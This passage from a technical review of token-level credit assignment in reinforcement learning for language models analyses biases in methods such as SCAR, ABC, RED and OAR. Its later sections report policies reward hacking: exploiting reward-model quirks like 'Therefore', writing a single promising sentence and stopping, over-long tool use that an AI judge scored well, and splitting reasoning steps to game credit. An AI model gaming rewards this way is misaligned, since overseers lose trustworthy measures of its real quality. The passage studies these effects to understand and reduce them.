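The full stop gets five times as much credit for the same result. If the policy uses each ending half the time, an accurate value function predicts a reward-to-go of 0.3, and the advantages are +0.2 and −0.2 instead of zero. Better value estimates can't fix this, because the value function is already accurate but predicts the wrong quantity. The corrected change in potential would be 0.3 for either ending.

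The bias does no harm when both endings score the same. But if the response with the full stop scores only 0.8, its last token receives 0.4, still four times as much as the exclamation mark, and training moves toward the worse response. The same would happen at any score above 0.2.

The direction of the bias can depend on an arbitrary constant. Reward models trained on pairs of responses learn only differences between scores, so subtracting 2 from every score would not change the model's preferences. In the original example, both responses would then score −1, and the last token would receive −0.5 for a full stop and −0.1 for an exclamation mark, so training would favour the exclamation mark. If the whole reward were given at the end of the response, the constant would cancel and training would favour neither ending.

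The size of the bias depends on the token's position. Suppose a token draws an extra 5% of the attention, taken evenly from the other tokens. If the token is near the start, nearly all of the extra comes from later tokens, whose rewards its reward-to-go already includes, so its reward-to-go barely changes. If it is near the end, nearly all of the extra comes from earlier tokens, and its reward-to-go rises by about 5% of the total reward. In Chan and colleagues' dialogue task, where rewards averaged around 6.5, that would be about 0.3, more than the 0.11 difference between ABC and an even split.

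This changes which attention errors are serious. The largest known excess is on the first token of a response, which received about 12.6% of the weight in one of the AttentionPO models. With reward-to-go, the first token is always credited with the full total, whatever its own weight, so a fixed excess there only shrinks the credit of all later tokens by about an eighth. An excess on closing punctuation, which Cao and colleagues observed in one of ABC's film reviews, is in the worst position because it is added to the credit of every earlier token.

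Splitting the reward evenly across tokens also biases learning. Suppose a response is 50 tokens long so far and will score 1 however it continues. If it ends at 60 tokens, the remaining tokens receive 10/60 of the reward, or 0.17. If it ends at 100, they receive 50/100, or 0.5. An even split therefore favours continuing when scores are positive and stopping when they are negative. Response lengths in Cao and colleagues' experiments ranged from 16 to 24 tokens for film reviews but from 8 to 256 for dialogue, so this effect could be much larger in dialogue.

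### Exact Shapley values can reverse a preference

SCAR has the same problem even when its attributions contain no estimation error. In the earlier film-review example, the reward model gave "not" a score of −0.2, "bad" −1.0 and "not bad" +0.6. Suppose it also gives "great" +1.0 and "not great" −0.6. The policy has written "not" and must choose the second word.

| Second word | Score of the response | SCAR's credit for the second word | RED's credit for the second word |
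|---|---|---|---|
| "bad" | +0.6 | −0.10 | +0.80 |
| "great" | −0.6 | +0.30 | −0.40 |

SCAR gives "great" more credit even though it leads to the worse review. The Shapley value for "great" is the average of its effect on an empty review (+1.0) and its effect after "not" (−0.4). This is a reasonable description of the finished text, and it puts most of the blame for "not great" on "not". But the policy has already written "not" when it chooses the second word, so only the −0.4 is relevant to that choice.

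SCAR usually combines the Shapley values with some of the ordinary end-of-response reward. Cao and colleagues gave the Shapley values a weight of 0.8 for film reviews and dialogue and 1.0 for summaries. With a weight of 0.8, "bad" gets a credit of +0.04 and "great" gets +0.12, so the order is still wrong. The first word's reward-to-go is the full score, so training adjusts the probability of "not" according to the score of the whole review. If the policy keeps choosing "great" after "not", it may learn to avoid "not" and so never learn to write "not bad", which scores well.

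These examples show that misplaced credit can harm training despite the proofs, but not how much harm occurs in practice. SCAR reached the highest reward in all three of Cao and colleagues' tasks, so any harm from bias there was smaller than the benefit. But ABC fell below plain PPO when Li and colleagues tested it against RED. They suspected inaccurate attention weights, but the bias in the reward-to-go could also be the cause, and it would remain even if the weights were perfectly faithful.

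### Rewards that depend only on the text so far

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) introduced reward redistribution for games in which the reward arrives long after the actions that earned it. Its first theorem, the general form of SCAR's, is that a redistribution that preserves the total reward also preserves the optimal policies. The theorem is about the total from the start of the episode, and its supporting lemma equates expected totals, not rewards-to-go.

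Arjona-Medina and colleagues also define a redistribution as *causal* if the expected reward for each step depends only on what has happened up to that step. SCAR and ABC don't meet this condition. Neither does look-ahead advice, an older shaping method whose rewards depend on the next action, and Arjona-Medina and colleagues point out that it therefore can't be used directly to choose the current action.

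For text, a redistribution that preserves the total reward is always safe in the sense of Ng and colleagues if it is causal, meaning that each token's reward depends only on the text so far. Text only grows, so each partial response has exactly one history. The sum of the rewards up to that point is therefore a function of the state and can serve as the potential. Causality also means that the earlier rewards in the reward-to-go formula are fixed before the policy chooses token $t$, so the biased term is zero.

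RED meets this condition. Its potential is the reward model's score for the partial response, and Li and colleagues prove that every token's advantage stays the same. RED's rewards depend only on the current state, because the current text contains the previous text. Li and colleagues, however, describe the rewards as non-Markovian, meaning that they depend on more than the current state, because each reward also uses the previous partial response.

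The result holds even if the reward model scores unfinished text badly. Suppose it overrates the response as soon as the word "However" appears. That word receives too much reward, but the response's final score doesn't change, so later tokens must receive that much less in total. The word's reward-to-go includes those later rewards, so the error cancels.

PPO often uses a $\lambda$ below 1, which discounts distant rewards, so the cancellation then depends on the value function. Adding RED's potential to the terms of PPO's advantage formula gives

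$$\delta_t = r_t + \big[V(s_{t+1}) + \Phi(s_{t+1})\big] - \big[V(s_t) + \Phi(s_t)\big]$$

where $r_t$ is the original reward. Training on RED's rewards is therefore the same as training on the original reward with the reward model's partial scores added to the value function's predictions. If the partial scores predict the final score well, PPO gets a head start. If they don't, the value function has to learn to undo them.

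This may explain why RED helped PPO much more than another algorithm, RLOO. On question answering with LLaMA-7B, RED raised the average reward by 2.02 with PPO but by only 0.33 with RLOO. RLOO compares each response with others to the same prompt and has no value function for the partial scores to improve. Li and colleagues instead attribute the difference to RLOO's heavy dependence on the quality and diversity of the sampled responses.

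It also limits what the test with added noise can prove. The last token's reward offset all the noise, so each token's own noise is added once and subtracted once in its reward-to-go, apart from the effect of $\lambda$. Only the noise on earlier tokens remains, and it doesn't depend on which token the policy chooses. A fixed bonus on every full stop would also have cancelled if it had been subtracted at the end. The test supports the claim that RED tolerates inaccurate redistribution, but that claim doesn't extend to methods whose rewards depend on later text.

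### The best redistribution pays the advantage

Arjona-Medina and colleagues' second theorem identifies the ideal redistribution, in which nothing that an action has earned is left for later. The expected reward for a step has to be the change in the expected final reward from one action to the next:

$$\mathbb{E}[r_t] = Q(s_t, a_t) - Q(s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$$

In a language model, choosing a token determines the next state, so $Q(s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$ equals $V(s_t)$ and the right-hand side is the token's advantage. In the arithmetic example, the ideal rewards are 0 for "First", +0.2 for "180" and −0.6 for "170". Each token's own reward would then be enough to judge it, without adding later rewards.

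Arjona-Medina and colleagues approximate this with a recurrent network that predicts the final reward after every step. Each step receives the change in the prediction, and any remaining difference from the actual reward is added at the end. On 52 Atari games, PPO with this method had a higher final score than plain PPO in 29 games and a lower one in 23. They preferred changes in prediction to integrated gradients, which use information from later in the sequence and so tend to produce high-variance rewards.

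They also warn that redistribution can create spurious rewards. If the prediction fluctuates while the true expected reward stays the same, every fluctuation becomes a reward or a penalty. These errors cancel in the full reward-to-go, as they do in RED. They don't cancel if an algorithm judges each token only by its own reward, so a predictor whose estimate always rises at "However" would teach the policy to write "However".

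### When a weight multiplies the advantage

Several newer methods, including FlowTracer and CSCR, multiply each token's GRPO advantage by a weight instead of adding up later rewards. An error in the weight therefore directly changes that token's credit.

Suppose a policy has reached a state where it will score 0.4 above the group's average whichever of two tokens it picks next. It picks each with probability 0.5. The attribution method gives the first token a weight of 2 and the second a weight of 0.5.

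A token's logit is the raw score that the model turns into a probability. Choosing the first token pushes its logit up by 0.5 per unit of credit, and choosing the second pushes it down by 0.5. The average push on the first token's logit is

$$0.5 \times (2 \times 0.4) \times 0.5 \;-\; 0.5 \times (0.5 \times 0.4) \times 0.5 = 0.20 - 0.05 = +0.15$$

With uniform credit, it would be 0.10 − 0.10 = 0. With misplaced credit, the policy learns to prefer the first token, although it is no better than the second. Rescaling the weights to average 1 within each response doesn't prevent this, because the two tokens are alternatives that appear in different responses.

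More generally, if the first token has probability $p$, the two weights are $w_1$ and $w_2$, and the expected scores relative to the group's average are $c_1$ and $c_2$, the push is

$$p(1-p)\,(w_1 c_1 - w_2 c_2)$$

Suppose the second token is better, with $c_1 = 0.2$ and $c_2 = 0.6$. Uniform credit correctly pushes the first token's logit down by 0.1. Weights of 2 and 0.5 instead push it up by 0.025, which favors the worse token.

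If the state is 0.4 below average, the push in the original example becomes −0.15. A consistently overweighted connective such as "Therefore" would become more common in solutions that are going well and less common in those going badly. If the choice to use the word came up equally often in both, a general preference for it could average out, but the model would still learn to use it differently depending on how the solution was going.

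The bias arises because GRPO compares each response with the group's average rather than with the reward the policy could expect from its current state. An accurate value function would give both tokens an advantage of zero, so the weights would have no effect. The bias is also smaller when the weights differ less. CSCR reduces a token's weight by at most 20% before rescaling, and weights of 1 and 0.8 would give a push of only 0.02 in the original example.

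### Random errors average out

Random weights behave differently. Suppose the weight $w$ has an average of $m$ and is independent of both the token and the outcome, given the text so far. With $\hat A$ as the response's GRPO advantage, the average update is

$$\mathbb{E}[w\,\hat A\,g_t \mid s_t] = m\,\mathbb{E}[\hat A\,g_t \mid s_t]$$

This is the uniform-credit update multiplied by a constant. The random weights change the update's size and add variance without favoring any token. For weights drawn evenly between 0 and 1, the average square is 1/3 and the square of the average is 1/4, so after rescaling the weights to average 1, a token's average squared credit is a third higher than under uniform credit.

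The average can't be split into these two factors if the weight depends on the token. A weight can also depend on the outcome. In the arithmetic example, 60% of solutions containing "First" are correct, the same as the overall rate. Suppose the word gets a weight of 2 in correct solutions and 1 in wrong ones. Its average credit is then 0.6 × 2 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 1 × 0.6 = +0.24, although its true advantage is zero. If only "First" were weighted this way, the policy would use it more, but if every possible first word were, they would all gain equally and no preference would develop.

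An attribution error that depends on a surface feature of the token is therefore worse than a random error of the same size. The choice of token determines whether it is a comma, a connective or a digit, so a weight that depends on such a feature also depends on that choice.

### An experiment with random and attributed weights

In *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning*, Li, Kang and colleagues (2026) ran the comparison this argument calls for, at least for random errors. Their method, OAR, weights each token by its influence on the answer the policy itself predicts. The weights don't reflect whether that influence made the answer right or wrong, because the answer checker's output is all-or-nothing and has no gradient.

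OAR comes in two versions. OAR-P replaces one token at a time with a padding token and measures how much the predicted distribution over answers changes, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$I_t = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\text{original}} \,\|\, P_{\text{token } t \text{ replaced}}\big)$$

This takes one extra pass through the model per token, while OAR-G needs only one backward pass. OAR-G adds a little random noise to all the embeddings and computes the divergence between the answer distributions with and without the noise. Each token's score is the absolute value of the divergence's gradient at that token multiplied by the token's embedding. The noise is necessary because the two distributions would otherwise be identical and every gradient would be zero, but it also makes the scores partly random.

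Both versions compress the scores with a logarithm and rescale them to run from 0 to 1 within each response. With $\hat I_t$ as the rescaled score and $\tau$ as a threshold, the weight is roughly

$$\omega_t = \begin{cases} \hat I_t/\tau & \text{if } \hat I_t < \tau \\[4pt] 1 + \beta\,\dfrac{\hat I_t - \tau}{1-\tau} & \text{if } \hat I_t \ge \tau \end{cases}$$

A final rescaling makes the weights average 1. The main experiments used $\tau = 0.4$ and $\beta = 2$, so weights ranged from 0 to 3 before rescaling.

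Li, Kang and colleagues checked the scores against what they call an oracle. They took a correct response, replaced one token with the policy's second most likely choice at that point, and let the policy finish greedily. If the new answer was wrong, they labelled the token a "causal pivot". Over 500 responses, the top-ranked tokens included more of these pivots when ranked by either version of OAR than when ranked by entropy (the policy's uncertainty at each token), and OAR-P's ranking included the most.

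The oracle lets the rest of the response change, so it is closer to the advantage than a test that only deletes tokens. But unlike the advantage, it doesn't account for how likely the policy was to write the token. Suppose the policy copies a digit correctly 99.9% of the time and a copying mistake would make the answer wrong. The oracle labels the digit a pivot, but its advantage is at most about 0.001 because the policy was almost certain to write it. The oracle also uses a single alternative and a single greedy continuation, so it can miss a token that raises the chance of success from 50% to 90%.

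The table gives average scores on mathematics benchmarks after training. The random-weight control gave each token a weight drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

| Token weights | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (GRPO) | 51.3 | 57.3 | 47.8 |
| Random | 51.1 | 56.8 | 47.8 |
| Entropy | 52.5 | 57.9 | 48.9 |
| OAR-G | 53.2 | 59.2 | 49.2 |
| OAR-P | 53.7 | 59.5 | 49.7 |

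Random weights lowered the score by at most half a point, about what the theory predicts for errors that add variance without bias. Unequal weights alone therefore don't help here, whereas Li, Dong and colleagues found that random boosts raised accuracy on the Countdown puzzle. OAR's gains of roughly 1.4 to 2.4 points must come from where it places the credit, unless they are variation between training runs, which can't be ruled out because the table gives no measure of spread. KTAE, a method that weights tokens by their statistical association with correct answers, reached 59.0 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so much of the benefit may be available without attribution. OAR-G took 1.4 times as long per token as GRPO, and OAR-P took 4.2 times as long.

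More accurate scores also went with better training results. Li, Kang and colleagues compared three ways to measure the predicted answer. The model trained with the measure that found the most oracle pivots reached 78.4% on the MATH500 benchmark, compared with 78.0% for the next measure and 77.3% for the one that found the fewest. These are only three data points, but their order is what one would expect if accurate attribution helps.

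The method of converting scores into weights mattered more than the choice of scores. In the next table, the model (Qwen2.5-7B) and the attribution method (OAR-G) stay the same, and only the threshold changes.

| Rule | GSM8K (%) | MATH500 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 82.0 | 52.7 |
| Equal weights (GRPO) | 90.5 | 75.8 |
| Boost only ($\tau = 0$) | 81.5 | 61.3 |
| Balanced ($\tau = 0.3$) | 91.2 | 78.1 |
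| Balanced ($\tau = 0.7$) | 89.8 | 74.2 |
| Suppress only ($\tau = 1$) | 85.2 | 70.1 |

The boost-only run learned quickly and then became unstable or collapsed, ending slightly below the untrained model on GSM8K. Even the balanced rule did worse than equal weights when the threshold was 0.7. The same attribution can therefore improve training under one rule and damage it under another, although both preserve the total.

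The collapse is hard to explain. With $\beta = 2$, boost-only weights run from 1 to 3 before rescaling, so no token gets more than three times the credit of another. The balanced rule lets weights fall to zero, and the larger relative differences should cause more bias if the scores are wrong. Li, Kang and colleagues find that higher thresholds concentrate credit on fewer tokens. Too much concentration may explain the poor result at $\tau = 1$, but it can't explain the one at $\tau = 0$.

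None of these runs used deliberately patterned errors. The random weights were too high and too low equally often on commas, digits and connectives, so the experiment confirms that random errors do little harm but can't show what happens when a method overweights every "Therefore". It also covers only mathematics, Qwen2.5 models and responses of up to 1,024 tokens. In the closest test of patterned errors, Li, Dong and colleagues boosted the tokens that their attention measures ranked lowest. This did clearly more harm than boosting random tokens, but they chose the tokens by attention score rather than by a surface feature.

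## Does precise credit reinforce a reward model's quirks faster than uniform credit?

In theory, precise credit reinforces a reward model's quirks faster than uniform credit, and much faster when the quirk is confined to a single token, but nobody seems to have measured the effect directly. Misplaced credit can distort training, but accurate credit can also do harm, because a faithful attribution identifies whatever raised the score, including a phrase that raised it for a bad reason.

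Suppose a reward model adds 0.1 to any answer that opens with "Certainly", whatever comes next. A faithful attribution assigns the 0.1 to that word. Spreading the 0.1 over the whole answer is less accurate, but the policy then needs more examples to learn to open with "Certainly". Making the attribution more faithful to a flawed reward model therefore makes the policy learn the flaw faster.

### An idealised calculation

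Take a response of 400 tokens, one of them "Certainly", and let its score be the sum of 400 independent effects, one per token. Each effect varies from response to response with variance $\sigma^2$. Under uniform credit, "Certainly" receives the whole score minus a baseline, so its credit varies with all 400 effects. A perfect attribution would give it only its own effect:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{uniform credit}) = 400\,\sigma^2, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\text{isolated credit}) = \sigma^2$$

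The number of responses needed to measure a token's average credit is proportional to this variance, so isolating the token's share reduces that number by a factor of 400. For example, if $\sigma = 0.1$, whole scores have a standard deviation of 2. Measuring the word's contribution of 0.1 with a standard error of 0.05 then takes 1,600 responses containing the word under uniform credit, and 4 with isolated credit.

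The word's average credit is 0.1 under both precise and uniform credit, so precise credit doesn't push the policy toward the quirk any harder. It does make the push less noisy, which allows larger steps or smaller batches.

The same arithmetic applies to good tokens. If every feature occupied one token, the policy would reach the same mixture of good features and quirks, only sooner. The mixture changes when some features take up more tokens than others. The gain for a feature that occupies $k$ tokens is $400/k$, because measuring its total effect means adding up $k$ noisy shares. A sound explanation that runs for 100 tokens gains a factor of 4, while the one-token quirk "Certainly" gains 400, so precise credit would favour the quirk. Token credit gains little on a preference for long answers, because no single token carries that preference.

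Worst-case theory gives even larger gaps. *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) considers a learner that must find the best response of $H$ tokens from a vocabulary of $A$. With one score per response, the learner has to try all $A^H$ responses, but with token rewards, $A^{\min(\xi+1,\,H)}$ samples are enough, where $\xi$ is small if the model already tends to choose the best response. For ten possible tokens, five positions and $\xi = 1$, that is 100 samples instead of 100,000. Unlike a neural network, however, this learner cannot generalise from one response to a similar one, so the result describes blind search better than fine-tuning.

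### Smaller gains in practice

Few methods isolate a token's effect as the calculation assumes. ABC and P2T give each token a share of a larger score, so the share varies with everything in that score. Doubling a token's share doubles both the signal and the noise. Methods that multiply the GRPO advantage by a weight have the same limitation, although a weight of 3 on "Certainly" does triple the average push on that token.

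SCAR and RED come closer because they credit a token with differences between scores, but PPO then adds the rewards of later tokens. With $\lambda = 1$, the credit for a token halfway through the response still includes the variation of about 200 effects, which reduces the gain from 400 to 2. With $\lambda = 0.95$, distant rewards count for less and the gain is about 39, provided the value function adds no noise.

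Ordinary PPO could also isolate the quirk without attribution if its value function were accurate, because the predicted reward would rise by 0.1 when "Certainly" appeared. The difference between precise and uniform credit is therefore largest for GRPO, which has no value function.

Many designers also keep part of the credit uniform as a safeguard. If half of the credit stayed uniform, the gain would be at most about fourfold even if the other half came from a perfect attribution, because the token would still receive half of every other token's variation. Once a batch is large enough to reveal the quirk despite the noise, the learning rate and the limits on each policy update determine how fast training reinforces it.

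Measured gains from precise credit are modest. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) tested a Monte Carlo reward, which estimates how promising a partial solution is by sampling ways to continue it. This reward was 1.56 times as efficient per update as GRPO with an outcome-only reward (interval 1.28 to 2.03), but less efficient per generated token and per GPU-hour because of the extra sampling. In a separate study with 14 pairs of runs, versions that gave this reward a low weight matched ordinary GRPO to within 3 points. A gradient-based test overestimated the training benefit of every reward it rated, which is a reason to distrust calculations like the one above as forecasts.

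*Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* comes closest to testing the speed claim. Its method assigns token credit by processing a response with and without the information behind one reward. GDPO, the comparison method, computes the same advantage for each reward but spreads it evenly over the response. In a tool-calling task with two rewards, the format reward depends only on whether the response has the required tags. The median run reached a format reward of 0.8 after 13 steps with token credit, compared with 19 for GDPO and 34 for GRPO, which adds the rewards together before normalising them.

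The comparison with GDPO is cleaner and gives a speed-up of about 1.5 times. The gap looks much larger after 10 steps, with the correct format in 97% of test cases against 2% for GDPO, because the other method's format accuracy has just jumped and GDPO's is about to. Final accuracy on the tool calls was close. The gain was therefore largest for the format reward, which depends on only a few tokens, as the $400/k$ argument predicts. However, the format reward was also all-or-nothing while the other reward gave partial credit, which may explain some of the difference.

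Correct formatting is wanted, so this is not reward hacking. But the method does not depend on the tags being useful, and a policy would presumably learn a useless tag just as fast. The paper's ethics statement acknowledges that more efficient optimisation also makes misspecified rewards easier to optimise.

Precise credit can also discourage a bad habit. In the paper's database-query task, a 3-billion-parameter model's responses were 40% shorter than with GDPO, which the paper attributes to withholding credit from reasoning that did not affect the query. Accuracy in this task also depended on where the credit was placed. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 73.2% with token credit, 71.6% with uniform credit, and 71.0% with the same token weights in shuffled positions.

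### Quirks in real reward models

Reward models do have quirks that precise credit could reinforce. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists long-windedness, agreement with the user, inflated politeness and formatting tricks among the surface features that policies exploit. It attributes these features to compression, since a reward model reduces many human values to one number and traits that are easy to detect survive the reduction. These traits are also easier to produce than better reasoning, so training drifts toward them.

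When an answer is a single token, that token receives the whole score, so there is no credit to divide. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) compared how ten reward models rank such answers to prompts like "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The rankings differed starkly, even between models from the same developer. A policy would therefore learn different words from different reward models trained for much the same purpose, and perfectly faithful attribution would reproduce each model's preferences. The differences don't prove that any of the models is wrong, since people also disagree about the greatest thing.

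Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested three process reward models for mathematics by using gradients to search for tokens that raised the scores of flawed solutions. With the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork model, adding 100 such tokens raised the average score from 0.24 to 0.95. The same tokens raised the score on unseen problems from 0.31 to 0.92. They were mostly connectives such as "Therefore" and "Thus", plus formatting marks. For this reward model, a method that put heavy credit on "Therefore" might be describing the score correctly.

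The attack's success depended heavily on the reward model. On the 7-billion-parameter Skywork model, the best result on unseen problems was a rise from 0.32 to 0.39, and on Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B the tokens lowered the score of the flawed solutions. Tiwari and colleagues attribute the Qwen model's resistance to scoring each solution by its worst step, so raising one step's score doesn't raise the solution's score if another step's stays low.

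Ordinary reinforcement learning exposed weaknesses in both families of process reward model. Tiwari and colleagues used GRPO to train a small Qwen policy on problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, with the process reward model's score as the only reward. With the small Skywork model, the reward climbed from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy never rose above 3–4%. With the Qwen model, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. That policy had learned to write a single sentence promising to solve the problem step by step and then stop. Because the response made no mathematical claims, it contained no incorrect step that would lower its score.

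They then measured how much of the Skywork gain came from style. On new problems, the untrained policy's solutions scored 0.246 and the trained policy's scored 0.641. When another model rephrased the trained policy's solutions without changing the mathematics, the score dropped to 0.472. The share of the gain that rephrasing removed is

$$\frac{0.641 - 0.472}{0.641 - 0.246} = \frac{0.169}{0.395} \approx 43\%$$

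The other 57% remained after rephrasing, so it presumably came from the content of solutions that looked convincing but were wrong. If the mathematics improved at all, it did not improve enough to produce correct answers. The policy could rarely solve these problems before training, so accuracy had little room to fall. The experiment is therefore better evidence that reward can rise without accuracy than that optimizing for reward destroys an existing skill.

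Before training, style seemed to have almost no effect on the larger Skywork model's scores, since rephrasing changed them by only −0.02 on average. After training against the smaller model, rephrasing lowered the score by 0.169. Model size may account for part of the gap. Another likely reason is that training reinforces the particular wordings that a reward model overrates, which are rare in ordinary text and so have little effect on an average over it.

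These policies appear to have received uniform credit, because Tiwari and colleagues reduce each solution's step scores to one number (the last score for Skywork and the lowest for Qwen) before training with GRPO. Uniform credit therefore did not prevent the hacking. The experiment did not test token-level credit, so it can't show whether more precise credit would have caused the hacking sooner.

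### Over-optimisation curves

To tell whether a policy is improving or exploiting a quirk, an experimenter needs a true reward to compare with the flawed one. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model as the true reward, in place of people. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with the gold model and used most of them to train smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. When they optimised policies against the proxies, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

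They plotted the gold score against distance from the starting model. With $d$ as the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained policy and the starting one, the curve for reinforcement learning is

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ describes the early gains, and $\beta$ describes how quickly over-optimisation reduces them. The gold score peaks where its slope is zero, at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, it peaks at 1.36 when $d$ is 2.7 and returns to its starting value when $d$ reaches 7.4. Gao and colleagues found that larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, while $\alpha$ was nearly constant.

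*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score, fits DPO and similar methods even though they have no separate reward model. Smaller models, and models that had to stay close to their starting point, relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting the training objective for length did not prevent the over-optimisation.

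Precise credit could change the outcome in two ways. It might move the policy along the same gold-score curve in fewer updates, so that a run of fixed length overshoots the peak. Stopping earlier would avoid that harm. Alternatively, it might lower the peak itself if the policy learned quirks faster than good features, and stopping early would then recover only part of the loss.

Some of Gao and colleagues' results suggest that the optimiser has limited influence on the curve. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, although one might expect the larger policy to exploit the proxy more. A penalty on KL divergence acted like early stopping and did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence. But all of these runs used the same PPO set-up, so they don't test a change in credit assignment.

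Chan and colleagues offer the main evidence that attribution-based credit is harmless. At almost every KL divergence, ABC's policies had a higher reward than those from ordinary training. The researchers report no more over-optimisation than usual, but add that they had "not explored this fully". An automated judge also preferred ABC's dialogue responses, which is some evidence that real quality had not collapsed.

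The comparison at equal KL divergence is weaker evidence than it looks, because it uses the proxy to measure reward. A policy that had efficiently learned the proxy's quirks would also score higher at the same KL divergence. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare optimisation methods, since a small, well-targeted change can alter behavior a great deal while adding little KL divergence. Changing one overrated word is an example of such a change.

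They compared reinforcement learning with best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ responses and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence to get the same gains. When they plotted gold score against proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between the scores and reached a higher peak gold score. Comparing credit schemes at equal proxy score would also be fairer than comparing them at equal KL.

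More recent theory puts a ceiling on what any credit scheme can achieve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model the possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $M$ be the number of preference comparisons, $K$ the allowed KL divergence, and $p$ the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The gain in true reward is then at most

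$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

With 300,000 comparisons and $p = 0.01$, the logarithm is 8.7, so the ceiling stops rising once the KL divergence passes 8.7. The bound holds for every policy that learns about quality only from the comparisons, regardless of how training divides the credit. Precise credit could therefore help a policy reach the ceiling sooner, but it could not raise the ceiling.

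Aouad and colleagues checked the scaling with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and their formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation. They optimised by best-of-$n$ sampling and by reweighting whole responses, neither of which assigns credit to tokens.

### Comparisons of dense and sparse rewards

No published experiment seems to have trained policies on one flawed reward model under several credit schemes and then scored them with a known true reward. The closest comparisons change the reward itself, usually by adding scores for intermediate steps.

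In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to edit film trailers with software tools, a job that can take more than 60 turns. One AI judge scored each turn. Depending on the task, a program, a different AI judge or both scored the final result. Scoring the turns and the result separately makes it possible to see hacking. Fine Cut, the longest of the four tasks, involves adding sound and transitions.

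| Training reward | Final score, all tasks | Final score, Fine Cut | Tool calls per run | Runs cut off by a budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.284 | 0.152 | 61.4 | 1.5% |
| Outcome only | 0.413 | 0.201 | 52.2 | 0.3% |
| Outcome plus turn scores, fixed weight | 0.334 | 0.239 | 165.8 | 44.1% |
| Outcome plus turn scores, weight reduced to zero | 0.447 | 0.293 | 99.5 | 6.2% |

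With a fixed weight on the turn scores, they kept rising after update 30 while the outcome reward fell. The policy had learned to inspect footage and reason at length, which the judge scored highly, and it often ran out of budget before it delivered anything. Reducing the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 kept the early benefit and avoided most of the fall in outcome reward.

This is a clear case of finer feedback leading to reward hacking, but the turn scores also added new information with new flaws, and the outcome-only policy was not trained on them. A run that averaged the turn scores into one number for the whole episode would have separated the effect of the flawed scores from the effect of assigning them turn by turn.

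Two other experiments have the same limitation. *RSPO* (2026) trained a policy for online shopping tasks on a dense reward alone, and its success rate rose and then fell while the dense reward climbed steadily. *ACE-SQL* (2026) trained a component that selects columns from a database. The component improved by 2.7 points with a sparse reward for selecting exactly the right set, and by 0.8 points with a dense reward for partial matches. The dense reward lowered the complete system's performance by 1.5 points, possibly because it favoured selections that were reasonable but incomplete.

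Sparse rewards are no guarantee of safety, since *ScalePRM* (2025) found that policies exploited outcome-only rewards as well as step-level ones.

In *S2T-RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) keep the reward model fixed and vary how finely they divide its score. They argue that very fine credit can "propagate local artifacts from the reward model", and propose dividing the score among sentences first and then, within limits, among the tokens of each sentence. By the end of training, this two-stage method had the highest reward and had moved furthest from the starting model, followed by token-only credit, sentence-only credit and ordinary training. Finer credit therefore optimised the reward model's score faster. Token-only credit was also less stable early in training when the learning rate was high.

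Instability is not the same as learning quirks, and Chen and colleagues did not measure a gold reward. Their preference tests contain an indirect clue. The two-stage method beat each of the simpler versions, by these margins:

| Judge | Against sentence-only credit | Against token-only credit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 54.5% to 35.4% | 48.6% to 41.6% |
| A larger reward model from the same family as the one in training | 49.5% to 44.6% | 52.2% to 43.5% |

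Token-only credit did relatively better with the outside judge than with the related reward model. The result should have been the opposite if token-only credit had taught the policy more of the reward model's quirks. This is weak evidence against quirk amplification, because the differences are small and the two simpler versions were never compared directly.

Wu and colleagues have the most consistent positive result. Adding P2T's token rewards to the outcome reward improved accuracy over GRPO in all 40 combinations of model and benchmark. Accuracy is a true measure here, so the process reward model's benefits outweighed any flaws it had. The outcome reward may have kept the policy from exploiting those flaws, but Zhao and colleagues' fixed-weight run also had an outcome reward and still went wrong. A process reward model that checks steps of mathematics may be harder to exploit than a judge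 that rewards careful-looking tool use.

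## Can a model learn to game the way credit is divided?

A model can learn to game the way credit is divided, at least when the rule combines scores for separate reasoning steps. In several training runs, policies learned to change how many steps they wrote because doing so increased their reward. For token weights based on attention or gradients, gaming is still mostly a theoretical concern.

A policy exploits the rule for dividing credit when it earns more credit for text that the reward model rates no higher, for example by splitting one correct step into three so that a sum over steps counts it three times. Exploiting the reward model is different. If a reward model overrates the word "Certainly", a policy gains by writing it however the score is divided. An experimenter can tell the two apart by keeping the reward model fixed and changing only the rule.

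### Adding up step scores

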